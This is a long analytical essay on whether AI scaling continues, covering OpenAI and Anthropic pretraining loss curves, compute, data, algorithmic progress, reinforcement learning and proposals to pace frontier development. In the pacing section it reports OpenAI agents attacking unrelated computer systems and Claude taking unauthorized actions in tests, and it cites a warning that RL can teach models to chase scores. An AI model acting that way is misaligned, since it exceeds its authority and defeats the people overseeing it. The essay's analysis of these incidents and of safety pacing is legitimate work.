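Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out code. This is a good reason to ignore small differences, such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, but a weaker reason to doubt the fall in 2026, which is about 70 times as large and built up over several releases. All the models were also tested on the same code, so an unusually easy sample would lower every model's score.

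A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could have distorted the earlier part of the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used another, whose vocabulary has about twice as many tokens. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. A larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the file in the example above went from 300 tokens to 270, its loss per token would rise from 0.80 to 0.89 without the model getting worse. An uncorrected switch would therefore have made the flat stretch look flatter than it was by hiding some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

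The earlier tokenizer change could not explain the drop in 2026, which came long after it. For a new tokenizer alone to lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761, it would have had to split OpenAI's code into 19% more tokens, whereas the earlier change produced fewer tokens.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects more broadly that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible. In an essay arguing against using loss alone as a safety limit, Kaplan suggests some ways it could happen. According to 机器之心's summary, a developer can make a base model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product by changing how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) near the end of pretraining, or by testing on text formatted differently from the training data. If OpenAI changed one of these things between GPT-5.2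 and GPT-5.3, part of the fall in loss doesn't reflect a better model. Outsiders can't rule that out without the training details. But Anthropic's loss also fell in 2026, on different data and with different models, and a quirk of OpenAI's testing can't explain that.

Ord also objects to measuring loss on code. Developers have been training their models on more code, so a model could get better at predicting OpenAI's codebase without getting better at much else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured their base models' loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the training data of every model ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the study's main finding hardly changed whichever text was used.

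That makes code a reasonable stand-in for general text, at least for those models. But each of Ivanov's three collections combined three datasets, and the correlations between single datasets were not always as strong. OpenAI's figure comes from a single codebase, and Ivanov's study did not include OpenAI's newest models. If Ord is right, the gain would be narrower than it looks but still worth something, since programming is one of the main jobs that developers want to sell agents for.

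### What a chart without compute cannot settle

Raschka takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining never hit a plateau, but he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The published charts show loss only by date, which is their most serious gap for judging whether scaling laws are bending.

Depending on the floor, OpenAI's progress since 2024 could reflect a modest increase in scale or an enormous one. Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants imply that ten times more compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that percentage applies to its code. If it did, the fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would equal the effect of roughly 3 times more compute with a floor of zero, 19 times with a floor of 0.50, and 260 times with a floor of 0.65.

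Better methods also make loss curves harder to interpret, because they lower the loss that a given amount of compute can reach. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, and in many cases far fewer. 机器之心 reports that this surprised people who had assumed much larger runs, and that Kaplan credits rapid improvement in algorithms. So loss could keep falling over time even if extra compute reduced it by less than it used to, as long as better methods more than made up the difference.

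GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, which looks like a small improvement for OpenAI's largest training run. Chen said the result matched the company's projections, but OpenAI has not released them. Without those projections, readers can't determine from the 0.876 in the table whether GPT-4.5 fell short of its scaling law.

### Catching up or speeding up

The curves also fit a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years or more and then caught up all at once. GPT-4.5 showed that OpenAI could reach a lower loss by early 2025, but the company went back to base models that had higher losses. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released more than a year later, only roughly matched GPT-4.5. Most of the fall to 0.761 came after GPT-5.5.

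According to Techkoll, METR thinks OpenAI's acceleration may look sharper partly because its loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. Percentage declines, which can be compared despite the different units, give this explanation some support. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Anthropic's fell by 15% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026. With the newest internal models as end points, both fell by 19%. The match may be partly luck, because the companies tested on different text with different loss floors. Still, they seem to have made similar progress overall, with nearly all of OpenAI's coming in the final year.

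If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the slope since February 2026 is a bad guide to the future, because those few months include several years of delayed improvement. The average over the whole series would be a better guess. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.23 in four years or a little more, or between 0.05 and 0.06 a year. That is more than twice the pace of the flat years and about a third of the pace since February. But OpenAI may instead have found a way to keep improving its pretraining faster than before. A few more models should distinguish the two explanations, because the decline in loss would slow once OpenAI had caught up.

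### A flat stretch that ended

OpenAI's later figures confirm that its base models stopped improving much, as skeptics noticed in 2024, with the expensive exception of GPT-4.5. But the skeptics who concluded that pretraining was near its limit were wrong. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 cannot have been close to the lowest achievable on this code, because a later model reached 0.732. The flat stretch was not a bend in the scaling law either, because losses later fell again. A slowdown in inputs, in which OpenAI reused similar base models and put its effort into reasoning, fits the evidence better, though only the missing compute figures could confirm it.

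The new pace can't continue indefinitely either. At 0.156 a year, GPT-6.2 Astra's successors would reach a loss of 0.50 in mid-2028 and zero in late 2031. Zero would mean predicting every token of a programmer's work with certainty, including variable names and the wording of comments, so the line has to flatten before then. Where it flattens depends on the floor, which nobody has measured for OpenAI's code.

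The next time one of these curves goes flat, the cause may be a deliberate pause, which looks the same as a failed training run on a chart of loss against time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心.

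## Whether compute, data and algorithms can keep improving

Pretraining loss was still falling at OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026. How fast it continues to fall depends on how fast developers can add compute, data and better algorithms. A developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year multiplies it by ten in 17 months. At 2.5-fold growth this takes two and a half years, and at 1.4-fold growth nearly seven. The scaling law holds in all three cases, but investors who had paid for fivefold growth and got 1.4-fold growth would think progress had almost stopped.

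Better algorithms work like extra compute. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, a developer can use its existing chips to train a model that would previously have needed three times as many. A slowdown in one input therefore holds back progress less if another improves faster.

### Chips, electricity and money

Most public estimates of AI computing power come from Epoch AI, which measures several things that grow at different speeds:

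| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips available | 3.3 times | since 2022 |
| Computing power of the largest single data center | 3.3 times | since August 2024 |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | latest year |

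The quarterly sales figure comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy NVIDIA's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, sales grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had no recorded sales by the end of July 2026.

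Epoch AI's growth estimate for all available chips is higher because it still includes the 2023 surge in sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold, growth in the total will slow toward the same rate.

Training runs have grown four- to sixfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, faster than the supply of chips. They can't keep outgrowing it indefinitely. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, its share of the world's new chips doubles every year, so a share of 3% would reach 96% in five years.

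Developers are still some way from that limit. The largest training run of known size in Epoch AI's findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per H100, the site could complete about 2.4×10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days, about five times as many as Grok 4 used.

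Electricity could become a problem sooner. The New Carlisle site has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, and the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that continues for three years and chips do 40% more work per watt each year, the record site would need about 14 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that all the AI computing in the world now draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York. Developers can link several sites for one training run, which spreads the load over more than one grid but does not remove the need to generate the power.

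Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, identify high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as the bottleneck in making AI chips. Few factories can also join the memory and processor in a single package precisely enough in large numbers. New factories would ease both shortages but take years to build.

The supply of compute for agents has grown faster than chip sales suggest. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing power. When a model writes one token at a time, the processor is often waiting for data from memory, so a chip with faster memory can serve more agents without doing more arithmetic per second. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that gains in inference performance can be much larger than raw speed suggests. But Epoch AI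 finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

Money may run out before electricity does. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, sell shares or borrow, and borrowing has tightened. AI developers' spending is rising even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

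If Anthropic's spending quadrupled each year, it would reach $160 billion a year by late 2027, $640 billion by late 2028 and $2.6 trillion by late 2029. Before then, spending will have to slow to a rate that revenue can support. Once a company's budget stops growing, its compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, its compute would take nearly seven years to grow tenfold, as in the slowest case above.

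The financial limit on compute rises if customers pay more, but training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year on the promise of future revenue alone.

### Models that used less compute than outsiders assumed

The best models may not need enormous training runs, which is a good reply to all these limits. According to Transformer, each new GPT model up to GPT-4 had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the last, so GPT-5 should have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but OpenAI broke the trend by using less. Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is stronger evidence because some of those models advanced the frontier.

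At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about four days at the New Carlisle site, or 69 million hours on a single H100. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, those hours would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Nearly all of that spending therefore went on something other than the final training run of a typical model.

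The disclosure is narrower than some headlines suggested. It does include RL, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. But "most" allows exceptions, and in a reply to that post Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute, suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be among them. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5 might have needed 3×10<sup>26</sup> operations and that Anthropic's next, larger model will probably use about 1.5×10<sup>27</sup>. These are an outsider's guesses, but McCandlish's statement doesn't contradict them.

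The count also covers only a single training run, leaving out the experiments that led to it and the generation of synthetic data. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan believes a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, but that he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic may be unusual. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures.

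If a strong model can be trained in four days at one site, shortages of chips and power won't soon stop developers from training better ones. The news is more mixed for data center owners, who can't count on giant training runs to fill their buildings and so depend on demand from research and, above all, from customers who use the models. Lower training costs also let more competitors in.

### Whether developers will run out of text

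Data is the input that skeptics most often expect to run short, because people write new text far more slowly than factories make chips. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repetition, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it in a single training run between 2026 and 2032.

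How soon that happens depends on the size of the training run. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock. Many current models activate only part of their network for each token and train on more text per active parameter. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the highest ratio Nesov considers, the same run would need 45 trillion tokens, or 15%.

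A developer would use the whole stock once in a run of 2.7×10<sup>28</sup> operations at the lower ratio, or 4.5×10<sup>27</sup> at the higher one. If training compute grew fivefold a year from 10<sup>26</sup> operations, runs would reach those sizes in about two and a half to three and a half years. Anthropic's runs are smaller, which makes the date later.

A developer can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* and fitted a formula for what repetition is worth:

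D′ = U + U r (1 − e<sup>−R/r</sup>)

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of times they are repeated after the first pass. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would train the model equally well, and r is a constant, estimated at about 15.4. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the unique text, compared with 4 times if all the text were fresh. Forty passes are worth only 15 times the unique text, and the limit for any number of passes is about 16.4 times. Four passes over the whole stock of text would therefore allow a training run with about 14 times as much compute, since compute grows with the square of the data when model size and data grow in proportion.

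Later work suggests developers can do better than this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and their co-authors studied how to train when data is scarce but compute is unlimited. They used much stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its training text, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. Their best recipe should eventually match the standard one with about a fifth of the data. But they used only 200 million tokens, and their claim that the gain persists at much larger scale is an extrapolation.

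Synthetic data, text that models write to train other models, has a worse reputation than it deserves. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that models get steadily worse if each generation learns mainly from the last one's output, with rare words and facts disappearing first. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers keep the human text. When they added synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse.

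The mix of rephrased and natural text matters a lot. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When given a large amount of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such speedup. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported a similar benefit from rephrasing for Kimi K2 in 2025. A model trained once on each of ten different rewrites of a set of texts answered 28.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for one trained ten times on the originals.

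Rewriting training text helps a model learn what the text contains, but it can't add a fact that is missing from both the text and the model that rewrites it. New training data is easier to produce for mathematics and programming, because a developer can generate many solutions and keep the ones that pass an automatic check. The check adds information that wasn't in the original data. Most business decisions have no such check, so a shortage of data could affect some kinds of agent work much sooner than others.

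As of December 2026, published loss curves show no sign of a shortage of human text. OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their pretraining fastest in the year when Villalobos and colleagues thought the stock of such text might begin to run out. Neither company discloses its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from more human text, more synthetic text or better use of the same text. The difference matters to investors because only gains from synthetic text or better use of existing text can continue for long.

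### How much of the progress in algorithms depends on scale

Researchers measure an algorithmic improvement by the compute it saves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

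In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where such gains came from, starting from an estimated 22,000-fold improvement over those eleven years. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they took from the literature, accounted for less than another tenfold, bringing the total to under a hundredfold.

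Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that save a larger share of compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM and found that they had different scaling exponents. Even a small difference in exponents can lead to large savings. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss above the floor falls as C<sup>−0.05</sup> with an old method and C<sup>−0.06</sup> with a new one, where C is compute, and that both perform equally well at some small scale. When the new method uses 100,000 times more compute than at that scale, the old method needs ten times as much as the new one to match it. When the new method uses ten billion times more, the old one needs a hundred times as much.

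When Gundlach and colleagues included effects of this kind, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it due to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Progress for small models was far slower than earlier estimates implied.

This weakens the common reassurance that better algorithms will sustain progress if compute stops growing. Some of the gains that researchers count as algorithmic progress would have stayed small without growing compute. But the study covers only published methods up to 2023, so it can't show whether the methods that Anthropic credits for its 2026 models depend on scale in the same way.

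Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who formerly led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in the essay *On the slow death of scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance has become too unreliable to bet on, and that better data, better training techniques and more compute when a model is used now bring larger returns. Small models keep overtaking much larger ones. Within about a year, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023. The published sizes and token counts imply that the smaller model used about a fifth of the training compute.

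Anthropic's disclosure supports Hooker's view that compute is a poor guide to how good a model is. But comparing an old model with a new one shows that methods have improved, and scaling laws can still hold when they do. Meta also trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which did better than the small one, so more compute still helps when the methods are the same.

### When AI does part of the research

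Developers say AI is already speeding up AI research, whereas skeptics of algorithmic progress usually assume that human researchers will keep finding improvements at roughly the old rate. The Irish Times (2026) reported that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI has become better at building its successors.

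McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add evidence from METR's tests of public models and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

These figures don't measure how much faster research goes. Code is only part of the work, and OpenAI's agents still fail at many of the research tasks its staff give them. If half the time in a project goes on coding and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole project still takes 55% as long. The other half may be spent waiting for experiments to finish, and those experiments need chips. An agent can test hundreds of ideas on small models with little compute, but Gundlach and colleagues' result implies that it would miss a method whose advantage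 appears only in large ones.

Still, the loss curves are more consistent with faster research than with a slowdown. The loss of Anthropic's models fell about twice as fast after April 2026 as before, in a year when most of them used modest compute. Amodei has a commercial interest in describing AI as powerful, but by autumn he was using the same evidence to argue for going slower.

### Slowing down on purpose

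Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development for safety reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, asked the US government in July to help build tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

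Amodei went further in September, calling in an essay for an immediate slowdown. The essay cites the speed of progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company, then common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue under this plan, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast". Within days, the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had backed the idea of a slowdown, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

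By then, Anthropic had already paused training in some environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after Claude took unauthorized actions in tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 moves the next model's pretraining from November to January, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

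Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. How much the wait slows this research depends on how much AI speeds it up, and the effect will be small if agents do little of the useful work.

Other developers have agreed to much less than the speeches suggest. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedded evaluators. Pachocki proposed common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that each company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected to relying on loss. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and could push developers toward smaller base models with much more RL, which might be harder to keep safe. As of early December, the two companies had not published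 a limit that both accept.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's approach slows anyone down, because the company is still racing toward superintelligence while it tries to set an example. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but six weeks of progress would barely show on the loss curve. At Anthropic's recent rate of 0.043 a year, it amounts to about 0.005, less than half the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the November internal model.

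If a longer pause did flatten the curve, the next model's loss would show whether the cause was technical. If the delay was a choice, the loss should be about what the scaling law predicts for the model's compute and data, or lower if researchers improved their methods in the meantime. If the scaling law had bent, the loss would be higher than predicted, and waiting longer would not help.

A policy limit on AI development and a bend in the scaling laws would also affect data centers differently. Westover and Sheffield (2026), for example, would restrict the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, but leave them free to use the rest on safety work and serving customers. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* defines the activities that such a rule would restrict. Existing agents could keep working under the rule, and the chips that run them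 could keep earning rent. Investors who had paid for models that now arrive later would lose out. A bend would hurt the same investors, and a change of policy would not rescue them.

A company that slows AI development on its own can do so only briefly before its competitors overtake it. A slowdown lasting years would need an agreement or a law, which would affect every developer it covers at once. It could also end as soon as governments changed their minds, so it is much harder to forecast than a shortage of memory or power.

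Outsiders may not be able to tell a slowdown chosen for safety from one forced by technical problems, because a developer whose training run had failed would have good reason to call the delay a safety measure. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that Anthropic's proposal was not "a genuine call to slow down". A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for the next stage of training. No evidence has appeared for either suspicion. Embedded evaluators with access to the training records could check whether a run had gone badly before the company announced its pause.

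## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as further ways to scale

OpenAI's products kept improving during the years when its pretraining loss barely moved, because the company trained its models with more reinforcement learning and let them reason at much greater length. A bend in the pretraining scaling law would do less damage than it first appears if developers can keep scaling these two methods. But if the methods brought only a one-time gain, the industry has already used up its best substitute for pretraining.

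### Models with the same loss and different scores

Some commercial models have almost the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. The losses and AECI scores in the table come from 机器之心's report on Kaplan's December post, and the last column gives Epoch AI's public scores with their 90% ranges. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

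| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

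On Anthropic's index, o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models have the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, and their ranges on the public index are far apart. The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 is small enough to be noise, but the step to 3.7 is too large to be noise.

Anthropic's 2026 models include a similar case. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but also a lower score, 175.8 against 177.4. Claude Fable 5.2, with almost the same loss as the August model, scored 179.4. The August model may not have had all the post-training a released product gets, so this is weaker evidence than the older comparisons.

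Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. But o3 also writes far more tokens than GPT-4o before it answers, and the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the model it was probably built on. At the same output length, the newer model did only a little better on a set of competition mathematics problems. Most of its advantage came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

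RL and longer reasoning work together because RL teaches the model habits that make extra tokens useful. Without this training, a model soon gains nothing from writing more. The developer pays for the RL once, but the tokens cost money each time the model is used.

### Where an RL run levels off

Pretraining had scaling laws for years before anyone published a comparable study of RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on one, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker rewarded the correct ones. Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They described its progress with this formula:

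R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R<sub>0</sub> is that share at the start, and C is the compute spent on RL. A is the ceiling, the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the S-shaped curve climbs.

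| Training setup | C<sub>mid</sub> (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer outputs | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other, so the differences between the 61%, 64.5% and 71% ceilings are probably real.

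With the standard setup, the formula predicts that an RL run will achieve 97% of its possible gain after 16,000 GPU-hours, so ten times more compute would add less than 3% of that gain. Near the top of this curve, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 99% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Pretraining approaches its limit much more slowly, since each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the loss above the floor under the law of Hoffmann and colleagues.

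Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. By the formula, that second half brought less than 5% of the run's total gain. An ordinary power law fitted to the same early data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the real curve was flattening near 65%. A developer who relied on the power law could have been badly disappointed even though nothing had gone wrong with the run.

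To keep improving a model through RL, a developer has to raise the ceiling on its performance. Some ways of doing this take little extra compute. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer outputs slowed improvement at first but led to higher performance in the end. A bigger base model had the largest effect, surpassing the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. RL can therefore only partly substitute for pretraining, because its ceiling depends on the base model.

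The ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. These runs used extra compute to repeat the same roughly 52,000 problems, so part of the flattening may come from a shortage of new ones. The study left RL for agents, which work through many steps with tools, to future research. Commercial developers can also train their models on many more tasks. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, each a set of tasks with its own rewards, according to 机器之心. But adding tasks raises the ceiling on useful work only if the rewards are right, and Kaplan warns that heavy training in a badly designed environment can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the job.

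### Ord's case that cheap gains are running out

Ord wrote in November 2025 that RL scales poorly and that the period when it was cheap to scale was nearly over. His argument starts with two charts OpenAI published with o1, which show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising with compute. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase thus added about 30 percentage points for inference and 16 for RL.

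Ord concludes from this that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, or 10,000 times more compute where inference needs 100 times. A later chart for o3 showed a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. The 10,000 figure is rounded. The first RL chart implies about 4,000 and the second about 7,000, which is still a very large increase in compute for the gain.

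RL was still an efficient use of compute because developers had started with so little RL. The table shows Ord's example, in which pretraining uses 1 unit of compute.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

The first increases in RL cost almost nothing compared with pretraining. Once RL and pretraining cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive, and each later one makes it nearly ten times as expensive. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point in July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and expected another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before RL became expensive to scale.

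Ord also estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match the improvement between GPT generations, which used to require about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that about 1,000 times more inference compute has the same effect. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would take a millionfold increase. For Grok 4, that would mean a million data centers as large as the one that trained it, which had 200,000 chips. The exact figure is very uncertain because it multiplies several rough estimates, but even an increase a thousand times smaller would be out of reach for now.

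That leaves longer reasoning, which Ord thinks is less attractive for a business. A model that needs 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much to run for every customer, and adding customers doesn't lower the cost of serving each one.

### Replies on RL, cost and pretraining

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL improves models largely by letting them use longer outputs, and that the newest abilities require expensive inference. Its main objection is that the price falls over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but that is still equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year.

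Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. It concedes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap models, which often learn by imitating the reasoning of larger ones and can fail outside familiar tests. The reply is also stronger for customers who want last year's abilities at a lower price than for a developer trying to advance the frontier, who has to pay the high price first.

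The second objection is that Ord's RL slope rests on a few points read from OpenAI's charts and reflects early methods. Performance with Khatri and colleagues' best recipe rose more than twice as steeply as with GRPO, the RL method behind DeepSeek's first reasoning model. Their runs were much smaller, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if a better method doubled the slope on Ord's charts, RL would need about 100 times more compute to go from 20% to 80% on AIME, the same increase that inference needs.

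Anthropic disclosed low compute totals, including RL, for most of its 2026 models, which gives this objection some support. Ord puts pretraining alone at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the models of o3's time. A total below 10<sup>26</sup> could include a large RL stage, but not one that has grown to thousands of times the size of that pretraining run. Anthropic's models still improved a great deal that year, so better methods must have accounted for much of the improvement.

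Vladimir Nesov disagrees with Ord about why pretraining seemed to stall. He thinks that growth in compute is slowing overall, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending, and that pretraining has no special problem. GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used a hundred times as much as the one before, so customers should have expected a smaller improvement. Ord doesn't dispute that the scaling laws may still hold, but he thinks each tenfold increase in pretraining compute now brings less practical benefit.

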